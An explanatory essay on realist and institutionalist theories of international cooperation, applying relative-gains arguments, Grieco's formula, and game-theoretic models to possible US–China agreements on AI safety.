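# Relative Gains, Offensive Realism and US–China Cooperation on AI

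## What is the realist objection to US–China AI cooperation?

Realism is one of the main traditions in the study of international relations. Realists explain what states do by power and insecurity. They argue that because there is no world government, each state has to look after itself and watch how strong the others are becoming. Their chief critics, the institutionalists, accept most of this but think rules and organisations can still get self-interested states to cooperate. The two camps debated this in the 1980s and 1990s, largely over trade, alliances and arms control. The debate bears on artificial intelligence (AI) because the United States and China are both leading developers of the technology and each other's main rivals.

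The United States and China might cooperate on AI by keeping a hotline to warn each other of accidents, a modest step in the spirit of the AI dialogue they announced in 2026, or by pooling research on keeping AI systems under control. More ambitiously, they might agree to limit how powerful a system either country may build.

A realist can object to such plans on two grounds:

- The relative-gains claim: a state may refuse a deal that makes both countries safer, because the deal helps its rival more.
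- The expansion claim: a rising China will try to dominate its region, and it will use any restraint that others show in order to expand.

### Anarchy and two ways of counting gains

Both claims start from anarchy, which in international relations means the absence of any authority above states that could enforce agreements or protect them. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer (1994) notes in *The False Promise of International Institutions* that anarchy in this sense has nothing to do with conflict. Canada and the United States have lived peacefully in anarchy with each other for two centuries. A buyer can sue a supplier who breaks a contract, and a householder can call the police about a burglar, but a government has no court that can force another government to keep its word and no police to call if another government attacks it.

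A state's absolute gain from a deal is what it gets, and its relative gain is what it gets compared with its partner. As Mearsheimer puts it, a government that cares only about absolute gains needs to know that the pie is growing and that it will get some of the growth. If it cares about relative gains, it must also consider how the pie will be divided.

Suppose the United States and China share a method for making AI systems more reliable. Both have fewer accidents, so both gain absolutely. But if one of them had kept AI out of its weapons because its systems were too unreliable, the method also gives that country a stronger army, and the other may wish it had kept the method to itself. The same worry can extend from one field to another. *Relative gains*, a unit of an Open University course on China and the United States, includes the example of a state that gives up trade benefits for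 fear that the other state will improve its security position.

### Waltz, Grieco, Mearsheimer and Keohane

Kenneth Waltz founded structural realism with *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Structural realists hold that anarchy and the distribution of power, rather than leaders or regimes, drive how states behave. If they are right, the prospects of an AI agreement depend mostly on the United States and China being great powers that nobody can protect from each other. It would matter little that one is a democracy and the other a one-party state, or that their presidents get on.

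Waltz wrote, in a passage that the Open University reproduces, that even large absolute gains for both sides will not bring them to cooperate "so long as each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities". The political scientist Joseph Grieco (1988) used this argument against the institutionalists in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*. He thought they had misread what realists mean by anarchy and so misunderstood why it makes states unwilling to cooperate. He also expressed the concern about relative gains as a formula, with a coefficient for how heavily a state weighs the gap between its partner's gain and its own.

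Structural realists disagree about how much power a sensible state should want. Defensive realists such as Waltz think that states care most about keeping their position in the balance of power. Mearsheimer (2009) sets out the reasoning in *Reckless States and Realism*. A state that gains too much power alarms the others, which build up their own forces or form a coalition against it. The state that sought dominance ends up worse off, as Germany and Japan did in the twentieth century.

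Mearsheimer leads the branch called offensive realism, whose members hold that great powers seek as much relative power as they can get. He was using the name by 1994 and set out the full theory in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He derives it from five assumptions, none of which requires any state to be wicked. States want only to survive, but they can never be certain of one another's intentions, and a state is safer the stronger it is compared with its neighbours. Each therefore has reason to take advantage of others when the odds are good. Their goal is regional hegemony, which means being the only great power in one's part of the world.

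The expansion claim is this theory applied to China. A stronger China would try to become the only great power in Asia, whoever governed it and however sincerely its leaders spoke of peace, and US restraint on AI would make that easier. Mearsheimer treats China as the power that others should contain. According to India's World, a foreign-affairs magazine, he regards Russia's present alignment with China as an anomaly, because Russia and the United States would otherwise have strong reasons to balance against China together. This admission matters because Russia's choice should be hard to explain with a theory that attributes so much to the structure of the international system.

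Institutionalists hold that rules and organisations help self-interested states to cooperate under anarchy. The view goes back to Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), which starts from the realists' own assumptions and tries to show that their pessimism does not follow. In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995), Keohane and Martin still accept that states are rational egoists, that no higher authority can enforce agreements, and that states cooperate only where they have substantial interests in common. They disagree with realists about whether rules make a difference under these conditions. Mearsheimer thinks that rules mostly mirror the balance of power. Keohane and Martin ask why, in that case, governments put so much money into bodies such as NATO and stake their reputations on them.

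### Either claim can be true without the other

The relative-gains claim does not depend on the other, though the two are easy to treat as a single argument because offensive realists hold both. Defensive realists accept the relative-gains claim without the other. Waltz advised against seeking hegemony, yet he also argued from relative gains that a weaker state should never join a stronger one in a conquest, because the stronger partner would take a disproportionate share of the spoils and become more dangerous to its helper. Grieco is a clearer example. He did more than anyone to make relative gains a subject of debate, and Mearsheimer lists him among the defensive realists with whom he disagrees.

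So showing that China does not want to dominate Asia is not enough to answer the realist objection. Even if the United States and China were both cautious and wanted only to keep their current positions, either could still reject a safety agreement that would benefit both if it feared the agreement would leave it weaker than the other.

The expansion claim can also be true on its own. Even if Beijing does intend to dominate its region, one cannot judge a particular agreement without knowing what it gives each side. A hotline for AI accidents gives an ambitious state very little that it could use against its neighbours, and a state that fears China has as much reason to want one as a state that does not. Mearsheimer himself points out that rivals make deals when the terms roughly match the distribution of power and neither side expects the other to cheat, and he cites the arms control agreements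 between the United States and the Soviet Union. The expansion claim is strongest as an objection to proposals for restraint, especially a limit that only one country observes.

Another reason to keep the claims apart is that China might try to dominate Asia even if offensive realism is wrong. Waltz did not think that states usually behave sensibly. On Mearsheimer's reading, he expected domestic politics, such as a powerful interest group or a leader with a bad idea, to push great powers into foolish policies repeatedly, and he expected the international system to punish them for it. Napoleonic France, Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany all sought regional hegemony, which Waltz would have advised against. A defensive realist can therefore believe that China has no good reason to seek mastery in Asia and still worry that it will. For the same reason, Waltz meant his theory to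 explain outcomes that recur across many cases, such as the coalitions that form against aggressors, and did not claim that it could predict Beijing's or Washington's next decision.

### Cheating is a different worry

People who doubt that the United States and China can cooperate on AI often worry that the other side will cheat, which is a simpler objection than either claim. Institutionalists share this worry and built their theory around it. Two games illustrate the problem of cheating.

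A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A secret AI race could have this structure. Two governments might promise not to train systems above a certain size, but each could gain a lead by breaking its promise if the other kept its own, and avoid falling behind if the other didn't. Trust would not solve this, because a government certain that the other would keep its promise would still do better by cheating.

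The assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, differs in that each side prefers to cooperate if it trusts the other to do so. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers half a stag to a whole hare, so neither wants to leave if the other stays. But a hunter who suspects that the other is about to leave does best to go after the hare at once. AI would fit this description if both governments believed that an uncontrolled system would be a disaster for everyone, including its builder. Neither would then want to race alone, and each would race only because it expected the other to. Jervis starts from a similar problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, where the lack of a sovereign over states makes it hard even for those satisfied with the status quo to achieve common goals.

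The two games call for different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, the task is to make cheating unprofitable. In Mearsheimer's fair description of their method, institutionalists would do this through rules that make a cheater likely to be caught, punished and denied the benefit of later deals, and that warn the victim early enough to protect itself. In an assurance game, evidence of good faith may be enough. Verification, which means checking that the other parties to an agreement comply, is useful in both.

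The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, in their ordinary forms, do not include the relative-gains problem. Each hunter wants his half of the stag and does not mind if the other eats well too. Mearsheimer observes that each player in the prisoner's dilemma cares about the other's choice only because it affects his own result. The problem arises when states also care how their gains compare. If the United States and China agreed to share safety research, and perfect verification ensured that both kept every promise, one country could still gain more from the research than the other. The country that gained less would have a grievance that inspectors could not remove, because nobody would have broken any rule. Mearsheimer argues that this grievance matters because a gap in gains can become a military advantage, which the stronger side can later use to coerce or attack the weaker. In his view,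 economic gains count too, since military strength depends on wealth.

Each worry corresponds to one half of the definition of anarchy. States fear cheating because no court will enforce a promise, and they fear a rival's larger gain because no police will come if the rival later uses it against them. Grieco's complaint about anarchy is best understood in terms of this second fear. The institutionalists he criticised wrote mostly about contracts that nobody could enforce, but a state can be quite sure that a contract will hold and still fear what the other party will do with its gains. The two fears overlap in practice. Mearsheimer notes that states fear cheating because it gives the cheater a relative advantage, and that the danger is greatest in military affairs, where the balance can shift quickly enough for the cheater to win a decisive victory. Better verification would reduce the fear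 of cheating, but not the fear that a rival will gain more from an agreement both sides keep.

Institutionalists have conceded part of the realist argument. Keohane acknowledged in 1993 that Grieco had drawn attention to a subject that writers like himself had neglected. Keohane and Martin then argued that unequal gains matter a great deal in some conditions and hardly at all in others, and that even where they matter, institutions can help by giving states reliable information about who is gaining what. Such information reassures a state that wrongly suspects its partner of gaining more. If the partner really is gaining more, though, the information confirms the fear, and the agreement survives only if the parties can change the terms or if the gap is too small to be dangerous. Realists accept that states can cooperate despite concerns about relative gains. Grieco, Powell and Snidal, in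 *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, state the realist position as the claim that fear of a partner's greater benefit "frequently impedes" cooperation, and Mearsheimer calls relative gains a serious impediment but denies that they make cooperation impossible.

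## Why would a state refuse a deal that leaves it better off?

Waltz argued that a state may refuse such a deal because an insecure state has to ask who will gain more. In a passage that the Open University reproduces, he calls the worry about unequal gains the first way in which the structure of international politics limits cooperation.

People rarely reject an ordinary contract because the other side gains more from it. Someone who is happy with the price of a car does not cancel the purchase on learning that the dealer made a large profit. Realists have to say why a government would behave differently, and whether the difference is large enough to stop an agreement that would benefit both sides.

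### From anarchy to the gap in gains

The car buyer can ignore the dealer's profit because the police would stop the dealer from using it to take the car back. A state has no such protector. Mearsheimer notes that in international politics only third parties can punish an aggressor, and they do so only when they think it is in their interest.

A state cannot rely on its neighbours' good intentions, which may be real today but, as Mearsheimer points out, can change quickly. It may therefore object to a particular deal because its rival can turn gains into military power. If a deal adds a little to one state's strength and a lot to its rival's, the state that gained less is richer but less safe. If it puts survival first, it may refuse the deal.

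The argument needs all of these steps, but they are not equally secure. In the realist account, anarchy and uncertainty hold for every pair of states at all times. But whether a gain can become military power varies from deal to deal, and anarchy doesn't determine it. Two governments that share a method for catching errors in medical software, for example, would have trouble turning it into a weapon. A claim that relative gains rule out an agreement on AI is therefore most open to question on whether the gains could become military power.

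### Grieco's charge against the institutionalists

Grieco complained that institutionalists had left this reasoning out. In his notes to *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, he collects passages in which liberal writers count only what each state receives. Ernst Haas, who studied European integration, wrote that West European states no longer argued over their slices of the pie so much as over how to make it bigger. Arthur Stein, a theorist of international rules, acknowledged that his assumption about self-interest was "very much a liberal, not mercantilist, view". Mearsheimer shares the criticism but doubts that the omission was deliberate. He finds little evidence that the institutionalists of the mid-1980s thought much about the distinction between absolute and relative gains.

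Grieco calls states "defensive positionalists". *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout 1992) quotes him as saying that their fundamental goal in any relationship is to prevent others from advancing in relative capabilities. Such a state will decline an agreement if it expects its partners to gain more. It may also join but sharply limit its commitment, or leave later if it sees its partners gaining more, even if it is still doing well in absolute terms. Negotiators would therefore still have to worry about relative gains after signing, for as long as the agreement lasts.

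### The formula

Grieco put the idea into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain and W is its partner's gain. U is what the deal is worth to the state after accounting for the gap between the two gains. The sensitivity coefficient, k, is how heavily the state weighs that gap. If k is zero, U equals V and the state cares only about its own gain. If k is above zero, a gap in the partner's favour lowers U and a gap in the state's own favour raises it.

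Suppose a deal gives state A a gain of 4 and state B a gain of 7. (The numbers here and in the other examples are made up, except for one pair from Lieshout.) If k is the weight each state puts on the gap between their gains, the deal is worth 4 − 3k to A. When k is 1, the deal is worth 1 to A, so A accepts. When k is 4/3, the deal is worth nothing to A, and above that A refuses, although accepting would have left it 4 better off. The deal is worth 7 + 3k to B, so B wants it whatever the value of k.

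A state with the smaller gain refuses when k is greater than V divided by the gap. Only the ratio of the two gains matters, so A would refuse gains of 400 for itself and 700 for B at the same values of k as gains of 4 and 7. This makes precise Waltz's remark that even large absolute gains will not bring fearful states to cooperate. A more even split does help. If A received 5 and B received 6, A would accept at any k below 5. Keohane and Martin think institutions can help states reach more even splits by showing governments who is gaining what. A small k blocks only very lopsided deals. At a k of 0.05, A would refuse only if B gained more than 21 times as much.

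Lieshout noticed that the formula is more lenient than Grieco's verbal rule, which has a state refuse whenever it expects its partner to gain more. In Lieshout's example, the state gains 25, its partner gains 60, and k is 0.7. Under the verbal rule the state refuses, because its partner gains 35 more. Under the formula the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state accepts. Lieshout concludes that the formula does not adequately represent the realist view. One could equally conclude that the verbal rule is too strong. Two parties hardly ever gain exactly the same from an agreement, so states that followed the rule strictly would sign almost none, and Mearsheimer himself says that states cooperate frequently.

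Lieshout's other objection is harder to answer. Grieco compares the partners' gains with each other, but a state also has to compare the deal with what will happen without one. A state threatened by a third country will accept an ally that gains far more from the alliance than it does, if the alternative is destruction. The same reasoning applies to agreements meant to prevent a disaster. Suppose that A and B would each lose 3 in an accident that the deal would prevent, and that the gains of 4 and 7 are measured from today. A now compares 4 − 3k with −3, so it refuses only if k is above 7/3. Anyone using relative gains to argue against cooperation on AI safety therefore has to say how bad the world would be without cooperation.

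### What happens when k is very large

If A and B have the same k, the worth to A and the worth to B of the deal with gains of 4 and 7 add up to 11, whatever the value of k, because the gap lowers the deal's worth to A by the same amount that it raises its worth to B.

| k | Worth to A | Worth to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 4/3 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | −26 | 37 | 11 |
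| 100 | −296 | 307 | 11 |

A's and B's payoffs from the deal always add up to 11, their joint gain, but at a k of 100 that total is tiny beside what A loses and B wins. Dividing every payoff by k changes none of the states' choices, and it makes the deal worth 4/k − 3 to A and 7/k + 3 to B. As k grows without limit, these values approach −3 and 3, which add up to zero. A game with this property is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side wins the other loses.

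In a zero-sum game there is nothing to negotiate, because any change in terms that benefits A hurts B by the same amount. Institutionalists would not expect their theory to help there. Mearsheimer points out that the theory covers states with mixed interests and explains little about states that think only in terms of winning and losing. So a realist who wants to show that cooperation between rivals is hopeless needs a very large k, the weight a state gives to relative gains. With a moderate k, some deals fail and others go through.

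### A stag hunt that turns into a prisoner's dilemma

Concern about relative gains can also spoil an agreement that benefits both sides equally, because it makes breaking the agreement more tempting. For example, in the version of the assurance game below, each side gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

| Outcome for a state | Its own gain | Its gain under the formula |
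|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 4 |
| It defects alone | 3 | 3 + 3k |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 |
| It cooperates alone | 0 | −3k |

If k is zero, a state that expects its partner to cooperate does best to cooperate too, since 4 is better than 3. Raising k doesn't change the payoff of 4, because both states gain equally from mutual cooperation. But a state that defects alone finishes 3 ahead, so its payoff rises to 3 + 3k. Once k is above 1/3, this is more than 4, and the state does better by defecting even if it is sure that its partner will cooperate. It also does better by defecting if it expects its partner to defect. Both states still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so the game has become a prisoner's dilemma.

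Concern for relative gains makes cooperation harder even when k is below 1/3. With k at zero, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that the other will. The required chance rises by the same amount as k, so at a k of 0.2 the state needs to be about 87 per cent sure. At 1/3 it needs to be certain, and above that even certainty is not enough. Two governments that agreed to hold back on a dangerous AI system might therefore need more confidence in each other than they could get, even if neither wanted to race.

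The change to a prisoner's dilemma depends on Grieco's assumption that states enjoy being ahead as much as they dislike being behind. That assumption fits poorly with his description of states as defensive, and with his comment, which Lieshout quotes, that the gaps favouring the partner are more important. If a state minds falling behind but gets no satisfaction from a lead, defecting alone is worth 3 at every k, mutual cooperation is worth 4, and the game remains an assurance game. Such a state needs more trust as k rises, but some amount is always enough. At a k of 1, it has to be about 83 per cent sure that its partner will cooperate. Reassurance may therefore work on a state that only wants to avoid falling behind, whereas one that wants a lead has to face a penalty for cheating.

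The low threshold of 1/3 also comes from the numbers chosen. If a side that defected alone got 1 instead of 3, k would have to be above 3 to turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. This helps explain Snidal's (1991) finding in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter much less if the situation was not already a prisoner's dilemma.

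### Why economic gains count too

An institutionalist might accept all this for weapons but deny that it applies to trade. Institutionalists had already distinguished the two when they wrote about cheating. A state cheated on a tariff deal can retaliate later, but a state cheated on a missile deal may not survive to do so. They therefore claimed that their theory applied to economic cooperation.

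If military strength depends on wealth, as Mearsheimer holds, relative gains matter in economic deals as well as military ones. A trade agreement that makes a rival much richer also gives it the means to build a larger army.

This shows that wealth matters to security in the long run, but not that every commercial gain does. A state can convert only part of its wealth into military power, and doing so takes time, so a government that sees its rival growing richer usually has years to respond. The worry is stronger when the civilian product itself has military uses. An improvement that makes an AI system better at writing software may also make it better at finding weaknesses in an enemy's software, without the state having to raise taxes or build factories first.

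### The deals that rivals do make

Mearsheimer concedes that rivals can strike deals that roughly reflect the distribution of power. This fits awkwardly with his claim, on the page before, that in any agreement a state wants above all to do better than its partner, or at least no worse. If both sides insisted on this, they could sign only deals with equal gains, but a deal that reflects the distribution of power between unequal states will normally give more to the stronger one.

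The two remarks are compatible if states care about their share of total power rather than the gap in gains. Suppose A has 60 units of power and B has 40. A deal that adds 6 to A and 4 to B leaves them with 66 and 44. B gains less than A, but their shares stay at 60 and 40 per cent, so neither state objects. A deal that adds 5 to each leaves them with 65 and 45, and A objects because its share falls to about 59 per cent. Under Grieco's formula, by contrast, B marks down the proportional deal by 2k, and neither state objects to the equal one.

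In any serious negotiation over AI, American and Chinese diplomats would have to argue about which terms are balanced. The country ahead could call proportional terms balanced, while the country behind could say the same of equal terms, and each would have a realist argument on its side. Concern about relative gains can make an agreement harder to reach even when both governments want only to keep their current relative positions, because they may disagree about which terms would do that.

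Mearsheimer does not think this kind of cooperation makes rivals less dangerous to each other. His examples include Germany and the Soviet Union, which joined forces against Poland in 1939, and the European great powers, which cooperated a good deal in the forty years before 1914 and then went to war anyway. But supporters of an AI safety agreement could accept this, because they want the agreement to prevent accidents, and it could do so even if the countries remained enemies.

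### Is k a taste or a forecast?

Two people could accept the formula and still disagree about every actual agreement, because the formula does not set the value of k. To argue for a particular value, they would need to know what k stands for.

Some of Grieco's critics read k as a taste, as though states disliked seeing others do better. This reading is natural because the equation includes the partner's gain in what the state values. Economists use the same expression for people in laboratory games who dislike receiving the smaller share, and for them the coefficient does measure a taste, although these people, unlike Grieco's states, may also dislike being ahead. Mearsheimer mentions a similar explanation, that it is human nature to compare one's own progress with that of others. But if k is a taste, anarchy does not explain it, because an envious state would resent its partner's larger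 gain even under a world government that kept the state perfectly safe.

Grieco's own statements fit better with the idea that states are predicting how a partner will use its gains than with envy. In a passage quoted by the Open University, he says that states guard their relative capabilities because these are "the ultimate basis for their security". According to Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on his argument, he also treats k as lower between allies, and higher when a state is in decline or when the gains convert easily into military power. This pattern is consistent with a reasonable fear of the partner, but not with envy.

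Grieco's formula can also be derived from a forecast, even if A cares only about its own gains. Suppose A thinks there is a probability q that B will later use its lead against A, and that each unit of the lead would then reduce A's gains by d. The deal is now worth V − qd(W − V) to A, which is Grieco's formula with k equal to q times d. If the deal gives A 4 and B 7, A should refuse it only if k is above 4/3. With q at one in ten, that means each unit of B's lead would have to reduce A's gains by more than about 13 units.

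Mearsheimer gives good reasons for thinking that no state can be certain of another's intentions, so q is never zero, but it does not follow that q times d is large. He would answer that war can destroy a state, so the possible harm is enormous. That is a serious answer if a small lead could decide a war, but otherwise the lead may do the weaker state little or no harm, however suspicious it is. As evidence that fear persists even among friends, he points out that Britain and France began to worry about a united Germany as soon as reunification was in prospect, after almost forty-five years of alliance. Despite their fear, both governments signed the 1990 treaty that settled the terms of reunification, so either they were not afraid enough to refuse or they thought that refusing would be worse.

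Powell developed the forecast reading by tying the concern for relative gains to the threat of war, and so to the weapons states have. In an exchange with colleagues, Grieco calls Powell's model constructive but complains that it leaves out other important sources of sensitivity. One possible source is strategic trade theory, according to which a government should help its own firms beat foreign ones because the country's prosperity depends on it. Mearsheimer reports that Grieco counts such reasons as realist, while Mearsheimer and Powell do not. Mearsheimer also agrees with Powell that fear for survival can hardly explain a concern about relative gains between the United States and Western Europe. Grieco's broader view lets him explain more cases, but it includes motives that don't depend on anarchy. Provinces of a single country, for example, also compete for factories, although a common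 government protects them all.

If k can come from so many places, it is too easy to explain any refusal by a high k and any acceptance by a low one. The state in Lieshout's example accepts at 0.7 and would refuse at 0.72, and nobody can measure a government's fears that precisely. A refusal is not even good evidence that k is above zero, because a government that cared nothing for its relative position might still walk out of talks to get better terms. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a post written from a bargaining perspective, gives the example of two states dividing a dollar. Each wants only the largest payout for itself, but a better deal for one is always a worse deal for the other.

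The post goes further and treats all gains as relative, because any good worth fighting over can be divided. This is less convincing for an agreement on AI safety, because the agreement may create the dollar that the parties then divide, and without it neither gets anything. Still, the example shows why one cannot infer k from a failed negotiation. Estimating k requires an independent judgement of what the partner could do with its gains, how soon, and how likely it is to do it.

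## When do relative gains block cooperation, and when not?

In 1991 the *American Political Science Review* published two models in which a state's concern for relative gains depends on its circumstances. In Robert Powell's model it depends on whether the state could gain from war, and in Duncan Snidal's on how many states are involved. If either model is right, an outsider who doesn't know a government's thinking can still judge whether k, the weight the state gives to the gap in gains, is likely to be high.

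### Whether war would pay

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, linked states' concern for relative gains to the constraints they face rather than to their preferences. Realists and institutionalists had usually traced their disagreement to preferences, with realists assuming that states want to do better than others and institutionalists that states want to do well themselves.

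The post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* compares states with firms. A monopolist and a firm with many competitors both want the largest possible profit, but the monopolist charges more because it faces a different market. Similarly, a state that cares only about its own gains may refuse a deal in one setting because its partner would gain more, but sign the same deal in another.

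For Powell, whether relative gains block cooperation depends on the cost of war. Suppose an agreement makes B richer than A, and B can turn its lead into a better chance of winning a war. If the cost of war is low, B will attack once it is strong enough. A can foresee this, so it refuses the agreement, although it does not mind B's wealth in itself. If the cost is high, B's lead is no use for conquest, and A can safely accept its smaller gain. States then behave as institutionalists expect because, as Powell writes in a passage Mearsheimer quotes, "the use of force is no longer at issue".

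A made-up example shows when relative gains give a state reason to refuse a deal. A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and each holds half of it. When they are evenly matched, B can expect 50 from a war, less the cost of fighting, so it does better to keep the 50 it has. If a trade deal then enriches B more than A and raises B's chance of winning to 60 per cent, B can expect 60 from a war, less the cost, so it gains by attacking only if fighting costs it less than 10. At a cost of 15, B would need a better than 65 per cent chance of winning before A had reason to fear an attack. These results do not depend on how A feels about falling behind.

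The result depends as much on what B already holds as on how strong it becomes. Powell (1996) argues that the probability of war depends on the disparity between the status quo and the distribution of power. If B already held 60 of the prize, a 60 per cent chance of winning would give it no reason to attack, however low the cost of war. If B held only 40 while the two were evenly matched, it would gain by attacking if war cost it less than 10, even without a trade deal. A deal that raised B's holding to 50 would then make A safer even though B gained more from it, so a partner's larger gain is not always a danger.

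Even when a trade deal would give B a reason for war, A can sign it and make concessions to B instead of refusing the deal or fighting. In the standard result, given in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, both sides prefer peace to war whenever A's share lies between p − cA and p + cB, where p is A's chance of winning and cA and cB are the two sides' costs of war. Suppose that war would cost A 12 and B 8, and that the trade deal leaves A with a 40 per cent chance of winning. Both sides then prefer peace as long as A holds between 28 and 48. A now holds 50, so handing over 2 is enough to remove B's reason for war. If the trade deal is worth 4 to A, it should still sign. It should refuse only if it would have to hand over more than 4, which happens only if war costs B less than 6.

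Mearsheimer doubts that Powell's reassuring conditions are common. He reads the argument as a version of the offence-defence balance, the idea that war is more likely when military technology favours the attacker. He objects that there is no agreed way to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, and that Powell offers no help with this and no historical examples. The complaint about examples is fair, but the one about weapons is weaker because Powell wrote about the cost of war, which can be high for many reasons. For instance, a country may be hard to occupy, or an invader may risk losing its trade with other countries.

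Mearsheimer's other objection is about nuclear weapons, which he accepts are defensive when each side can destroy the other no matter who strikes first. A war between the United States and the Soviet Union would have done both far more harm than any prize could justify, so Powell's argument suggests that neither should have cared much about the other's gains. Yet the two competed intensely for decades, and Mearsheimer says relative gains mattered greatly to them. This is good evidence against the claim that states are indifferent to gaps in gains when war would be very destructive. It is weaker evidence that such gaps prevent cooperation, since the superpowers did reach arms control agreements, which Mearsheimer cites as deals between rivals.

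The Cold War also shows that a state can exploit a lead without fighting. Mearsheimer mentions coercion alongside aggression, and a stronger state may extract concessions or win over third countries. Powell's condition is therefore more defensible if broadened to say that a gap matters if the stronger side can use it to take something from the weaker without unacceptable losses. Nuclear weapons make invasion too dangerous, but they do less to deter milder kinds of pressure.

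### How many states are involved

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal accepts that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but finds that they matter less as the number of competitors grows. His reason, which Mearsheimer quotes, is that a state among many can protect itself through coalitions, and "the less well united one's potential enemies, the safer one is".

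The deal that gives A 4 and B 7 shows how this can work. If there are only two states, the deal is worth 4 − 3k to A, which refuses when k is above 4/3. If there is also a third state, C, which takes no part and gains nothing, and A splits its concern equally between B and C, then A loses 1.5k for being 3 behind B and gains 2k for being 4 ahead of C. The deal is now worth 4 + 0.5k to A, so A accepts whatever the value of k, and the more it cares about its relative position, the more it values the deal.

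C gains nothing while A and B both move ahead, so by the same calculation their deal is worth −5.5k to C. C's best response may be to join the deal or find a partner of its own. Concern about relative gains can therefore spread cooperation, because states that stay out fall behind those that cooperate. This fits Snidal's conclusion that relative gains may affect who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate world politics.

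The example depends on two assumptions, and both are doubtful for the United States and China. The first is that A worries equally about B and C. If more than four-sevenths of A's concern (about 57 per cent) is about B, A will again refuse when k is high enough. If nine-tenths is about B, the deal is worth 4 − 2.3k to A, and A refuses when k is above about 1.7. That is not much higher than the threshold of 4/3 with no third state. A government that watches only one other country is therefore in the same position as in a two-state world, even though there are nearly two hundred countries.

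The argument also assumes that C gets nothing. If A and B share a discovery and C picks it up for free, gaining 5, A falls behind both of them. The deal is then worth 4 − 2k to A, so A refuses when k is above 2. A is still somewhat readier to sign than it would be with no third state, but it accepts at every value of k only if C gains 1 or less.

Grieco attacked a different assumption. According to Mearsheimer, Snidal's formal model assumes that gains from cooperation "are proportional to the size of the involved states" and that the partners share them equally. Two states of the same size would then always gain the same amount, so a deal worth 4 to one and 7 to the other could not arise. Mearsheimer concludes that this essentially erases the relative-gains problem. In the abstract of their exchange, Grieco and colleagues say more mildly that the assumptions let Snidal avoid the realist arguments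 instead of confronting them.

The criticism is right about lopsided deals, which were Grieco's main subject. But a model with equal gains can still show how concern for relative position can spoil a stag hunt. Snidal also answered Grieco with a further proof, meant to show that Snidal's main result, that this concern weakens as states are added, does not need the assumptions Grieco disliked. The example with C supports this, since the gains there are unequal and the third state still saves the deal. Mearsheimer notes that Grieco himself briefly made a similar point about the distribution of power in his 1988 article.

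The serious question about Snidal's argument is whether the world resembles his model, and Mearsheimer says it rarely has. Systems with several great powers have usually had five or six, often of very unequal strength, and Snidal gives no example of one in which the great powers largely ignored relative gains. Snidal accepts that concern about relative gains has important consequences when there are only two states or a small number.

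In *Trading with the Enemy*, Liberman (1996) expected that security fears about relative gains would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War, partly because he thought the new world had several poles. With alliances so fluid, he argued, a state was unlikely to make itself safer by cooperating less. That reasoning fits the United States and China poorly today, because each is the other's main rival. Another of his points applies however many major powers there are. A government that cuts economic ties to protect its position can end up less secure as well as poorer, because the resulting conflict may make its rival more threatening.

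### Answering a gap with arms

A state that gains less may also be able to accept the deal and guard against the consequences, as James Morrow argued in *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?* (1997). If the other state spends part of its larger gain on weapons, the first can spend part of its own gain to keep up.

*The Relative Gains Problem*, a teaching page from Game Theory 101, explains that states can spend the wealth from trade on schools, parks and health care, or on military technology. Suppose that B spends a tenth of its gain of 7, or 0.7, on arms. A can match that and still have 3.3 left from its gain of 4, so it is richer than it would be without the deal and no weaker relative to B. To prevent A from matching it, B would have to spend more than 4 of its 7 on arms. If B always spends a tenth of its gain, A can match it unless B gains more than ten times as much as A. The teaching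 page likewise says that states prefer no trade only when the terms are extremely disadvantageous.

In the example, each state spends 0.7 on weapons, which makes neither safer and reduces the joint gain from 11 to 9.6. But each is still better off than if it had refused the agreement, so a cautious government that made this calculation would sign.

The argument assumes that A can see what B is spending, has time to respond, and gets roughly as much force for its money as B does. These assumptions are least reasonable when the deal transfers a military capability directly. If B learns from A how to make an AI system reliable enough to put in its weapons, A may not be able to buy an equivalent advantage even by spending all of its smaller gain.

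### Bargaining instead of fear

Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that both sides of the debate misunderstood how states come to cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt give each government two choices, to cooperate or defect, but he points out that in practice governments can write an arms, trade or environmental treaty in many different ways. Several versions may be better for both states than no treaty, but the two rank them differently, so they must bargain over which version to adopt before they can worry about cheating on it. Fearon therefore models cooperation as a negotiation over terms, followed by a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each state has some reason to break them.

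Fearon's main finding is that states can find it harder to settle the terms of an agreement when they expect to deal with each other for many years. The terms matter more if the agreement will last, so each side has more reason to hold out for better ones. Institutionalists had argued that expecting a long relationship makes cooperation easier, because a cheat then has more to lose, and Fearon agrees that it helps with enforcement.

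Suppose A and B can split a yearly gain of 11 either as 4 for A and 7 for B, or as 5 for A and 6 for B. Each believes that holding out for a year, during which neither gains anything, will make the other give in. If the agreement will last only two years, A should accept 4 a year now, because the total of 8 is more than the 5 it would get by holding out. If it will last ten years, A expects 40 from agreeing now and 45 from holding out. B likewise expects 60 from accepting 6 a year now, and 63 from holding out for a year and then getting 7 a year for nine years. Both therefore hold out, though at least one of them must be wrong that the other will give in. After a year they have lost the 11 they would have shared and may be no closer to a deal.

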